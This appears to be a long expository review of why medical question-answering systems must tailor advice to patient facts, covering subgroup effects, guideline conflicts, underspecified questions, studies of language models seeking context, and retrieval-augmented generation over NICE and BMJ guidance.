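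Trials report averages because nobody can both take a drug and go without it during the same illness. Researchers compare groups instead. In 2020 Kent and colleagues published *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, which advises researchers on working out how a treatment's effect differs between patients. One of its main points is that patients who start at different risk can gain very different amounts from a drug, even if it reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. As a simple formula:

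net benefit = r × (1 − RR) − h

Here *r* is the patient's risk without treatment, *RR* is the ratio of risk with treatment to risk without it, and *h* is the added risk of an equally serious side effect. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a fifth (RR = 0.8) and causes serious bleeding in 1% of patients. For someone with a 20% risk of a heart attack, the drug lowers that risk by 4 percentage points and adds 1 point of bleeding risk, for a net benefit of 3 points. For someone with a 2% risk, it lowers the risk by only 0.4 points, so it does more harm than good. If half the people in a trial were at each level of risk, the average net benefit would be 1.2 points. The published conclusion would favour the drug, although it was a bad choice for half the participants.

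Kent and colleagues recommend grouping patients by overall risk, calculated from several characteristics, before looking at one characteristic at a time. This helps only with characteristics the researchers recorded and patients they enrolled.

Studies often exclude the patients with the most complicated illnesses. *The Wait is Over* (Pycraft, 2026) summarises IDSA's new advice that patients who are improving can usually stop treatment after five to seven days, rather than the 10 to 14 days advised before, even if the infection has spread beyond the bladder. But most of the supporting studies excluded people with catheters, weakened immunity, chronic kidney disease or an infected prostate, and these patients may still need longer courses.

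Pycraft's summary of this guideline includes prostate infection in IDSA's new "complicated" category, but according to The Hospitalist's summary, the guideline does not cover treatment of bacterial prostatitis. A system that retrieved only Pycraft's list of categories and the recommended treatment length could tell a man with an infected prostate to stop treatment after a week.

Two trials described in *Antibiotic duration for common bacterial infections*, a systematic review, suggest that fever can affect how long men need antibiotics. Among men without fever, symptoms cleared up in 93% after seven days of antibiotics and in 90% after fourteen. Among men with fever, treatment succeeded in 56% after seven days and 78% after fourteen. The trials used different drugs, so fever may not explain the whole difference. The trial of men without fever also did not confirm infection with urine tests,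 so it may have included men with no infection, which would make the two courses look more alike than they are. Still, it would be risky to store the answer "seven days is enough for men" without mentioning fever.

### Patients with several illnesses

Clinical guidelines usually cover one disease at a time. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases*, Boyd and colleagues (2005) applied every relevant guideline to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic lung disease. She would have had to take 12 drugs in 19 doses a day and follow complicated instructions about diet and exercise. Some treatments for one of her conditions could also make another worse. For instance, anti-inflammatory painkillers ease arthritis but can raise blood pressure.

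Trimethoprim, an antibiotic used for urinary infections, can raise blood potassium, as can spironolactone, a common drug for heart failure. A stored answer about the infection and another about heart failure may each be correct, but following both could endanger a patient.

*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) describes an automated search for conflicting recommendations in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. A language model turned each recommendation into a rule with a condition and an action. A logic program then checked whether the same patient could meet the conditions of two rules with incompatible actions.

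| Relation between the two conditions | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They overlap | 2,442 | Recommend the drug for diabetes with reduced kidney function; do not give it to someone with symptoms of low blood pressure |
| One is a special case of the other | 115 | Avoid metformin if eGFR is below 45; never give it if eGFR is below 30 |
| They are identical | 37 | Continue the drug in patients on dialysis; stop it in patients on dialysis |

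By these counts, 94% of the conflicts arise only in patients who meet two separate conditions, although Xie and Du's summary gives 90.6%. Either way, someone who read the guidelines one at a time would miss most of the conflicts.

The count is a poor guide to how many patients face a conflict. A single warning about low blood pressure conflicts with every recommendation that could apply to the same person, so a few warnings can produce hundreds of conflicting pairs. Doctors would also settle many of these cases easily, since a warning normally outweighs a general recommendation. The metformin example is more a difference in strength than a contradiction. Despite their paper's title, Xie and Du detect conflicts and leave resolving them to future work.

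An expert checked 565 of the automatically written rules and found errors in about a fifth. In more than half of the faulty rules, the language model had left out a condition that was clear from the text around the recommendation. For example, a sentence under the heading "Treatment for T2DM" (type 2 diabetes) might not repeat that the patient has diabetes. Splitting a guideline into short blocks for retrieval can lose such conditions too.

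Language models were poor at finding conflicts by themselves. On a test of 226 pairs of rules, GPT-5 found 18 of the 97 conflicts, while Xie and Du's automatic method found about 87. The comparison favours their method because they drew the test pairs from its output, and experts then corrected them. GPT-5 is also more than a year old.

### Hospitals and countries

The right answer can also depend on which country the patient is in. NICE recommends three days of nitrofurantoin for a woman with a simple bladder infection. IDSA recommends five, according to Guideline Central's pocket version of its advice, *Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infections*. *Short-course intravenous beta-lactams for uncomplicated cystitis in hospitalized patients* explains that doctors give nitrofurantoin for at least five days because little evidence supports shorter courses.

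The two bodies differ more sharply over kidney infections. For patients well enough to take tablets, IDSA prefers fluoroquinolones, such as ciprofloxacin, or a combination drug containing trimethoprim. It regards older relatives of penicillin, such as cefalexin, as a fallback. NICE puts cefalexin first and reserves ciprofloxacin for patients who cannot take the other drugs, because British regulators restricted fluoroquinolones in January 2024 over rare but disabling side effects. A pool of British and American pages would contain both recommendations, and the retriever would rank them regardless of where the patient lives.

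Hospitals within one country differ too. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education*, compared 102 handbooks that 23 American transplant centres give to patients. They used 1,115 questions, mostly from public websites and patient forums. A language model answered each question from every handbook to which the question applied, or reported that the handbook did not address it. The model then compared 1,772,261 pairs of answers.

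In 91.1% of the pairs, at least one handbook had no answer. Among the 156,876 pairs in which both did, the results were:

| Relation between the answers | Share |
|---|---|
| They add compatible details | 57.3% |
| They agree | 22.9% |
| They differ in substance | 19.8% |
| They directly contradict each other | 0.06% |

Direct contradictions were very rare, at 87 pairs, but disagreement was much more common on some topics. When the model compared heart transplant handbooks on dental care, it found that 52 of the 97 pairs with two answers differed in substance.

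Medical sources sometimes differ for good reason, since kidney and lung patients may need different monitoring. One kidney handbook schedules blood tests weekly for the first month and then monthly, while a lung handbook schedules them every Monday and Thursday for twelve weeks. A system that pools the handbooks and returns the best match could give a lung patient the kidney schedule.

It is less clear how much the centre itself matters. Handbooks for different organs at the same centre agreed slightly more often than handbooks for the same organ at different centres (86.1% against 83.7%). When Li, Padman and Krishnan used only short handbooks that the model could process in full, the gap almost disappeared. The labels are also imperfect. Two people who checked 200 pairs agreed with each other on 73% of them, and the model's labels matched each person's about as often. Some apparent differences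 between handbooks may come from the model's mistakes in finding or writing the answers.

The missing answers may be the more serious problem for patients. Handbooks had no answer to 82.1% of the questions about reproductive health, even though the model found the most differences on the timing of pregnancy after a transplant. Many handbooks were not meant to cover the subject, and centres may discuss it with patients in person. But an assistant that has only the handbooks would either have no answer or have to use another centre's advice.

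### The case for a single answer

Much medical advice is the same for nearly everyone. NICE tells people with a bladder infection to drink enough fluids, consider paracetamol for pain, and seek help if their symptoms get worse quickly or do not start to improve within 48 hours of starting antibiotics. A stored answer with this advice would be useful to all six patients in the first table, as long as it did not delay treatment for the woman with the kidney infection.

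Medicine also sometimes drops distinctions that prove unnecessary. IDSA used to classify every urinary infection in a man as complicated. Since 2025, its definition has depended on whether the infection has spread beyond the bladder. The review *Urinary Tract Infections* adds that diabetes and weakened immunity no longer make an infection complicated by themselves, though the choice of drug may still differ between men and women.

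An average result often holds in the relevant subgroup too. In the BALANCE trial, researchers randomly assigned 3,608 hospital patients with bacteria in their blood to seven or fourteen days of antibiotics. The Hospitalist reports that the shorter course was no worse for survival, either overall or among the 42% whose infection began in the urinary tract. Separate advice on treatment length would therefore not have helped the urinary patients.

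Apparent differences between subgroups are often due to chance. If a drug has the same effect on everyone and researchers run *n* independent tests for differences, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With ten tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. A well-known example comes from ISIS-2, a 1988 trial in which aspirin clearly reduced deaths among people having a heart attack. When the researchers divided the patients by star sign, aspirin seemed slightly harmful to those born under Gemini or Libra. A false result about women or people over 70 would sound more plausible than one about star signs, and could easily end up in a stored answer.

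Tailoring can also introduce mistakes. Suppose one fixed answer is right for 90% of patients, while a tailored system needs five facts about each patient and records each fact correctly 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the system records all five correctly for only about 86% of patients (0.97⁵). It might then do worse than the fixed answer, although a wrong fact does not always change the advice; for example, recording a patient's age as 50 instead of 40 makes no difference to the treatment of a bladder infection.

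Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Taking an antibiotic for four unnecessary days usually does less harm than spending three days on a drug that cannot reach an infected kidney. A designer could therefore start with the few facts that identify the most dangerous cases, such as fever, flank pain and pregnancy, and add others only when good evidence shows that they change the treatment.

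## Questions that leave out what the answer depends on

A system can tailor its advice to a fever or a pregnancy only if it knows about them. Someone who types only "Can I take ibuprofen?" has given the system almost none of the information the answer depends on.

A question is *underspecified* if it leaves out a fact about the patient that the right answer depends on. In the earlier notation, *q* is underspecified if two people with different facts could both type it on the same day and c(q, p₁, t) ≠ c(q, p₂, t). "What kind of drug is ibuprofen?" is short but not underspecified, because the right answer is the same for everyone.

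People mostly leave facts out because they don't know which ones matter. *PROPER Agents* (Kaur, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls considerations outside a person's awareness "unknown unknowns". A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, for an irregular heartbeat may not mention it when he asks about a headache tablet, because he sees no connection between the tablet and his heart.

### A single exchange and a consultation

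In a consultation, the doctor can ask for missing details. A good doctor stops asking once all the remaining possibilities call for the same action. For example, a woman with a urinary infection and signs of sepsis should go to hospital whether or not she is allergic to penicillin, so the question about allergy can wait until she gets there.

Getting the missing details takes several turns. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *RealMedDial*, transcribed 2,637 consultations from videos that 59 Chinese doctors had posted online. The conversations averaged 9.2 utterances, compared with 3.3 in the largest Chinese collection from online health forums. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers removed single-turn conversations and the doctors chose which videos to post. The doctors could also take examination results into account, which a website usually cannot.

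The consultation records in Huatuo-26M end after one reply, and their questions average 46 Chinese characters, only a sentence or two. Li and colleagues noted that several turns might be needed and planned to work on dialogue systems next.

### Four possible replies

A system that receives an underspecified question has four main options:

| Option | Reply to "Can I take ibuprofen?" | Main weakness |
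|---|---|---|
| Answer for the commonest case | Yes, at the dose on the packet. | Wrong for anyone with a reason to avoid it |
| List every case | Yes, unless you take blood thinners, have had a stomach ulcer, are pregnant, and so on. | Readers must recognise their own case |
| Ask | Do you take any other medicines? | Takes time, and the reply may be wrong |
| Refer | Ask a pharmacist. | Delays the answer |

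A system that treats every message as a new search can't usefully ask for the missing fact, because it can't use the person's reply. Referral is the best choice when finding the missing fact requires a test or an examination. For example, few people know their own kidney function.

### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if the possible replies would lead to different advice, and if the improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. Let *r* be a possible reply, *a* a piece of advice, and U(a, r) the average benefit of that advice to people who would give that reply. The value of the question is

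V = Σ P(r) × maxₐ U(a, r) − maxₐ Σ P(r) × U(a, r)

The value of a follow-up question is the average benefit when the system chooses the best advice after each reply, minus the average benefit of giving everyone the single best piece of advice. If the same advice is best after every reply, the question has no value. For example, the advice about ibuprofen is the same whether an otherwise healthy adult is 30 or 40.

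Suppose 1,000 adults with a headache ask whether they can take ibuprofen. It suits 900 of them, but the other 100 should avoid it. Of those, 50 take blood thinners, 30 have had a stomach ulcer and 20 are in the second half of pregnancy. Ibuprofen scores 10 points for each person it suits and minus 100 for each person it doesn't, because it can cause serious bleeding or harm an unborn baby. Paracetamol is a little less effective but safe for all of them, so it scores 7 points per person. These numbers are invented, and the real list of reasons to avoid ibuprofen is longer.

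The commonest answer, "yes", is right for 90% of these people, but its average score is −1, because the harm to the other 10% outweighs the benefit. Recommending paracetamol to everyone scores 7. Asking can improve on that:

| What the system asks about | Advice to people who report no problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Paracetamol | 7.0 |
| Blood thinners | Paracetamol | 7.0 |
| Blood thinners and ulcers | Ibuprofen | 7.6 |
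| Blood thinners, ulcers and pregnancy | Ibuprofen | 9.7 |

Asking only about blood thinners doesn't improve the advice here. Of the 950 people who don't take them, 50 have another reason to avoid ibuprofen, which is enough to keep paracetamol the better advice for the group. A system that judged each question separately would therefore never ask the first one, although asking all three would gain 2.7 points per person. It should either plan several questions ahead or combine the three into one.

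### Tests with simulated patients

Early language models rarely asked for missing facts. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into conversations by hiding most of each patient's record. The tested model saw the exam question, its answer options, and the patient's age, sex and main complaint. In one case, a 40-year-old woman has trouble sleeping, little appetite and no energy, and the model must choose the best treatment. The hidden part of her record mentions hopelessness and poor concentration, which point towards depression.

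At each turn, the model could ask a question or choose an answer. A second language model played the patient and replied with facts from the record. The results for GPT-3.5 on 1,273 exam questions were:

| Information and options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exam question only | 36.7% |
| Age, sex and main complaint | 45.6% |
| The same, with the option to ask | 42.2% |
| The same, with the option to ask and a confidence check | 50.2% |
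| Full record | 55.8% |

Giving models the option to ask questions reduced accuracy by 11.3% in relative terms across all the models in the study, which included GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3. In most cases the models asked nothing. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or asked for facts that weren't in the record. Its questions still brought in useful information. When the researchers removed the repetitions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, GPT-3.5 scored 2.3 points higher than it had without asking, so part of the problem was that it used the answers poorly.

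The confidence check worked better. Before each turn, the model explained what information was still missing and rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It answered only if the rating was high enough. This closed roughly half the performance gap between the short description and the full record, though all of these models are now obsolete.

*INFOGATHERER* (2026) describes a more systematic way to choose questions, using retrieved documents. For a person with a sore throat and a cough, the system retrieves medical texts and considers allergy, flu and COVID-19. It can assign belief to a group of diagnoses without dividing it among them. For example, the texts might justify a belief of 0.6 in "flu or COVID-19" and leave 0.4 undecided among all three. When the system needs a single probability for each diagnosis, it splits each amount equally among the diagnoses it covers, so COVID-19 gets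 0.6/2 + 0.4/3, or about 0.43.

The system then selects the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most, such as whether the person has lost their sense of smell. Early questions are meant to split up the broad groups, and later ones to distinguish between the single diagnoses that remain. The system answers once one possibility reaches 0.85, and abstains if none does within 15 turns.

With the small model gpt-5-nano, this method answered 69.3% of medical exam questions correctly in an average of 7.4 turns. A method modelled on MediQ reached 59.1% in 10.7 turns, and simply telling the model to ask a question or answer reached 41.6% in 2.1 turns. Success rose to 74.6% when the researchers replaced the retrieved textbook passages with reference text the model had written itself, so retrieval wasn't the reason for the medical result.

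These success rates are an imperfect measure of how well a system fills in missing facts. One of the paper's example questions is about the normal pressures in the right side of the heart, which do not depend on anything the patient could add. The system also keeps asking questions until it is 85% sure of one diagnosis, whereas a doctor may stop sooner. For example, a doctor may not need to tell flu from COVID-19 in a healthy person with mild symptoms if both call for the same advice.

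### Scores for seeking context

Many newer evaluations use HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. A language model grades each reply against criteria written by physicians. One of the benchmark's seven themes is context-seeking, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) defines as noticing that important clinical details are missing and asking for them. Overall scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, according to OpenAI. But *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, a survey from August 2025, described context-seeking as still unreliable.

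Training can improve how models answer incomplete questions. In *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 artificial health questions, some of them deliberately incomplete. A model answered each one, checked its own answer for missing information, poor communication and safety risks, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. They also trained it on a stronger model's answers, and this step accounted for more than half of the overall gain.

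The HealthBench score of Qwen3-32B, an open model, rose from 46.1% to 63.8%. Its score for context awareness, which covers more than asking questions, rose by 19.4 points. Its communication score fell, perhaps because the answers became longer.

In one test conversation, a user listed a 13-year-old's vaccinations, mentioned a mild rash and asked about the next injection. OpenAI's o3 answered as if a vaccine had caused the rash. The retrained model gave a provisional answer, followed by a question about how long the rash had lasted and an explanation of why this mattered.

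By 2026, the best models seemed to ask for context at least as reliably as physicians replying in writing. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians with unlimited time and internet access wrote replies to health conversations, and other physicians judged them alongside models' replies. Failures to ask for needed context were less common in GPT-5.5 Instant's replies than in those of the physicians or older models. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and physicians may ask fewer questions when writing one reply to a stranger than when talking to a patient.

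HealthBench Professional, a harder test based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots, came out in April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives scores of 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for the underlying GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for physicians' written answers. Vellum, an AI software company, reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 63.4 and Claude Fable 5 60.9 later in the year.

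These are overall scores, so they don't show how often a model asks for a missing fact. They also come from unusually hard cases. About a third of the examples come from physicians who were trying to expose weaknesses, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. The main scores include an adjustment for length, which reduces the advantage of listing every possible case. LLM Reference, a site that collects test results, lists a preview of GPT-5.6 at 58.7 before the adjustment and 57.0 after it.

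### The Oxford study

All these tests leave out the person who has to describe the illness and act on the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) included that person in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each from five choices, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. One of the three chatbots, Command R+, used retrieval-augmented generation, searching the internet before replying. Each group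 gave 600 responses between August and October 2024.

When the researchers gave them the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

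The conversations show where the correct conditions were lost:

| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, at some point in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The drop between the first two rows averages about 26 points. Missing information probably explains much of it, although the models also misread some messages. The drop between the second and third rows is larger, at 34 points or more, and happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly any better at picking out the right ones. Better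 questions from the model would therefore address only part of the problem.

The researchers also read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

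Two people given the severe headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. The sudden onset was an important detail because it suggests bleeding around the brain. But the other symptoms could mean meningitis, which is also an emergency, so by the rule above the model could have sent both people for urgent care without asking about the onset.

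Participants acted out written scenarios, and people who are actually ill may describe their symptoms better or worse. The three models are about two years old, and replies from newer ones request more context more often. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results with real users.

The study also casts doubt on tests with simulated patients. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%. The model's results on each scenario only weakly predicted people's choice of action, and did not predict how often they named a relevant condition. MediQ and INFOGATHERER also used simulated patients, so their results may not hold for real patients.

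### The costs of asking

Questions take time, and people may give up before they get an answer. In the ibuprofen example, suppose 30% of people leave without any advice when the system asks its three questions. The average score falls from 9.7 to 6.8, slightly worse than recommending paracetamol to everyone. If the system recommends paracetamol first and then offers to check whether ibuprofen is suitable, those who leave still have safe advice, and the average is 8.9. The retrained model's reply about the rash followed the same order.

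Kaur and colleagues reduce the burden differently, with a system that predicts which considerations the person has overlooked, adds the most important ones to its reply, and asks at most one question. On medical questions, this raised the average quality score of a small Llama model from 2.19 to 3.86 out of 5. But GPT-5 assigned the scores using criteria that rewarded covering overlooked considerations, so the result doesn't show that patients would make better decisions.

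People may also answer wrongly, for example because they don't know that one of their tablets is a blood thinner. If 10 of the 100 people who should avoid ibuprofen say that they have no reason to, the average score falls from 9.7 to 8.6. Asking remains better than recommending paracetamol to everyone until about a quarter of these people answer wrongly. With a more dangerous drug, a much lower error rate would make the questions useless. A system can allow for some doubt, as INFOGATHERER does by giving a hesitant reply less weight than a definite one and treating contradictory information as a reason to be less certain.

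Medical records and past conversations could supply many facts without the system having to ask. A list of prescriptions is probably more reliable than a patient's memory of drug names, but it may not include aspirin bought at a supermarket, and a record from March won't show a pregnancy that began in June. Chat history may also describe someone other than the patient, since many people ask on behalf of a child or an elderly parent. A system that finds warfarin in the history could ask, "Is this for you, and are you still taking warfarin?" That is quicker to answer than an open question about medicines, and it doesn't depend on the person knowing that warfarin matters.

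## Whether adding a language model to retrieval solves the problem

If a woman says she is 20 weeks pregnant and asks how to treat her bladder infection, a question-matching system would probably return the most common answer, three days of nitrofurantoin. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system can retrieve NICE's full guideline, including its recommendations for different groups of patients, and the language model can then account for her pregnancy and recommend seven days instead.

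The best reason to think that adding a language model solves the problem is that the reply then depends on the patient facts *p* as well as the question *q*, so the accuracy ceiling for systems that use only *q* no longer applies. Nobody has to write a separate answer for every kind of patient, and a change in guidance requires only a new document.

### RAG on NICE guidelines

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) report encouraging results for this approach. They divided 300 NICE guidelines into 10,195 passages and searched them with both BM25 and dense retrieval. Another model then re-ranked the best candidates by reading each one together with the question. To test retrieval, the researchers had a small language model write questions from the passages. On 7,901 of these questions, the system ranked the source passage first 81% of the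 time and in the top ten 99.1% of the time.

The researchers then gave the top ten passages to several language models, which answered 70 questions drawn from the guidelines. One of the main measures was faithfulness, the share of claims in a reply that the source text supports. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% with the passages and 34.8% without them. A true claim still lowers the score if the source text doesn't support it, so the lower figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of the model's claims were false.

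Seven British clinicians graded replies from two models, giving GPT-4.1 an average of 98.7% for accuracy and o4-mini 96.6%. They judged none of the replies completely wrong. These are very good scores, but the questions were easier than many that patients ask. Each could be answered from a single guideline, and the published example, about which babies are more likely to develop serious jaundice, has the same answer whoever asks. The researchers also didn't test whether the system would decline a question that no guideline covered.

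### Faithfulness and applicability

A faithful reply can still be wrong for the patient, because faithfulness measures only whether the retrieved text supports the reply. A reply is *applicable* only if it matches c(q, p, t), the right advice for this patient on this date. Suppose a woman with fever and flank pain, which suggest a kidney infection, is told to "take nitrofurantoin for three days", advice retrieved from NICE's guideline on bladder infections. The reply scores 100% for faithfulness because the guideline supports every claim, but too little of the drug reaches an infected kidney. A reply based on a withdrawn guideline can also score 100%.

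Leaving out a warning doesn't lower the faithfulness score either. The clinicians marked an average of 3.0 of o4-mini's 70 replies as unsafe, compared with 1.0 of GPT-4.1's, although the two models' faithfulness scores were almost identical (99.5% and 99.3%). Most of the unsafe replies were incomplete, for example because they omitted some of the criteria for cancer screening.

Checking whether a reply is faithful to a guideline requires working out which patients each sentence of the guideline covers. The lowest-scoring reply from o4-mini was a correct one about thyroid tests. The guideline's layout made one instruction look as if it applied only to children, so the grading model marked it as unsupported for adults. A model that writes replies could misread a guideline in the same way.

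### Four steps to the right advice

To give applicable advice, a RAG system has to find the right document, choose the right branch of the guideline, apply its thresholds correctly and resolve any conflict with other guidance. If each step succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier steps have succeeded, all four succeed only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

This is a rough guide, because the steps matter less when the model can already answer the question from its training. But a bad passage can make a model get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly by itself.

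### Irrelevant passages

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) examined the retrieval step. They took 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of American medical licensing exams, and listed the facts an adequate answer to each would need. A dense retriever designed for medicine then found 16 passages per question in a mixed collection of texts, and 18 medical experts judged whether each passage contained any of those facts.

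| | Patients' questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Essential facts that the passages covered | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

These results are far worse than those for NICE guidelines, where the right passage was missing from the top ten less than 1% of the time. One likely reason is that the NICE test used questions written from the passages. The NICE system also searched a small, uniform collection. By contrast, when Kim and colleagues retrieved passages for a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, some of the passages were about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, included this material in its reply.

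Retrieval made the replies slightly worse overall. With retrieval, GPT-4o's factual accuracy, scored by whole replies, fell from 68.0% to 62.0%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. In one case, GPT-4o described 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study that used that dose to measure how the body handles the drug and did not examine safety.

Retrieving passages that lacked an essential fact also seemed to make the models more likely to omit it. Llama included such facts 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered the same questions without retrieval. When the passages contained the fact and Llama cited them, its coverage rose from 51.9% to 57.1%, but this happened too rarely to make up for the other cases.

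The researchers then tried two improvements. The model first wrote out its reasoning about the question, and the system used that reasoning as the search query. A filter trained on the experts' judgements then removed irrelevant passages. They tested the system with both changes on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks, 1,278 published cases from the journal *JAMA* and 2,019 dermatology records. It beat ordinary RAG for all nine models on the benchmark questions. On the *JAMA* cases, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 5.0 points compared with no retrieval.

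But the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did no better with the improved version than with no retrieval. For GPT-5.4, ordinary RAG lowered accuracy on the *JAMA* cases by 5.0 points, and the improved version still left it 1.0 point below its score without retrieval. Searching with the model's own reasoning can also miss the correct diagnosis when the model's first guess is wrong. In one child's case, the first guess was parvovirus, and the search returned passages about parvovirus but none about the correct diagnosis, a tick-borne infection called ehrlichiosis.

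Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of the established medicine in these benchmarks. Retrieval should help more with information that a model could not have learned, such as a guideline published last month or a hospital's own protocol, but the benchmarks contain little information of this kind.

### The Google Research study

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google Research tested both familiar and recently changed guidance. They built patient cases from 436 BMJ Best Practice monographs, which are long reference articles that each cover one condition. Of these, 354 were American editions and 82 were International editions of the same topics.

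A Gemini model converted each monograph into lists of possible diagnoses, tests and complications, and a branching tree of treatments. In the tree for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, one branch is for unstable patients, who get an electric shock to restore the rhythm, and another is for stable patients, who get drugs to slow the heart and prevent clots. Each path matches a kind of patient to the treatment they should get, so the model could write a case based on it. Automated checks compared the cases with the monographs. The core test contains 3,200 American cases, 800 each on diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications.

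Seven Gemini models wrote a plan for every case. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded all the plans on a four-point scale, and only the top grade counted as following the guidance. The table shows the share of plans that did so for the weakest and strongest models:

| Information given to the model | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The case only | 71.6% | 83.1% |
| The case and web search results | 71.9% | 83.4% |
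| Up to five monographs that the model chose | 73.2% | 88.9% |
| Excerpts that the model chose from up to five monographs | 78.5% | 91.3% |
| The right monograph in full | 77.5% | 92.4% |
| The relevant excerpt from the right monograph | 86.1% | 96.2% |

Web search added only 0.8 points on average across the seven models. Having the model write four drafts and merge them added 2.2 points without search. The models probably knew most of the American guidance already, which would fit Kim and colleagues' explanation.

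Access to the monographs helped much more, provided the model picked the right one. Gemini 3.8 Flash could choose up to five from a list of 354 titles. Its choices included the monograph behind the case for 97.3% of treatment cases, 88.8% of test cases and 88.0% of complication cases, but only 56.1% of diagnosis cases. A treatment case usually names the disease or makes it fairly obvious, whereas a diagnosis case might describe a patient with fever and fatigue, who could have any of dozens of conditions, each with its own monograph.

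Some of the misses were probably harmless. In some diagnosis cases, by design, the patient has a different disease from the one the monograph covers, so another monograph might be just as useful. The strongest models also got about 90% of diagnosis cases right without any documents. But choosing a document by its title works worst when people don't know what is wrong with them, which is often why they consult a system.

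Retrieving more monographs did not help much. When the researchers raised the retrieval limit from one to nine, the average share of retrieved monographs that were correct fell from 58.3% to 19.2%. The quality of the plans hardly improved beyond a limit of three.

### Choosing the branch and applying the threshold

All seven models did better with a short excerpt than with the full monograph. Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute this to the full monograph's competing branches, which cover many groups of patients, degrees of severity and lines of treatment, so the model can follow a recommendation meant for a different patient.

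For example, one patient had back pain with foot weakness, which calls for an immediate MRI. With the excerpt, Gemini 3.8 Flash ordered the MRI in most runs. With the full monograph, it usually delayed or declined the MRI because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks. In a case of suspected late Lyme disease, the guidance allowed only one of two antibody tests once symptoms had lasted more than four weeks. The model followed this rule when it had the excerpt but ordered both tests when it had the full monograph.

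A model can also miss a threshold in the text it has been given. One woman's blood counts were still getting worse 72 hours after a caesarean. According to the monograph, this timing points away from HELLP syndrome, a pregnancy complication, and towards leukaemia. The model still suggested HELLP and left leukaemia off its list of possible diagnoses.

The researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash to sort its own remaining errors:

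| Error | With the excerpt | With the full monograph |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a first treatment or main test | 1.01% | 1.49% |
| Delayed something urgent | 1.04% | 1.58% |
| Applied the wrong group, threshold or contraindication | 0.82% | 1.99% |
| Left out a secondary check | 0.96% | 2.55% |
| Total | 3.83% | 7.61% |

The percentages are shares of all plans. No clinician checked the categories, so the exact split is uncertain. The split still fits the explanation about competing branches, because errors about the patient's group or threshold more than doubled with the full text.

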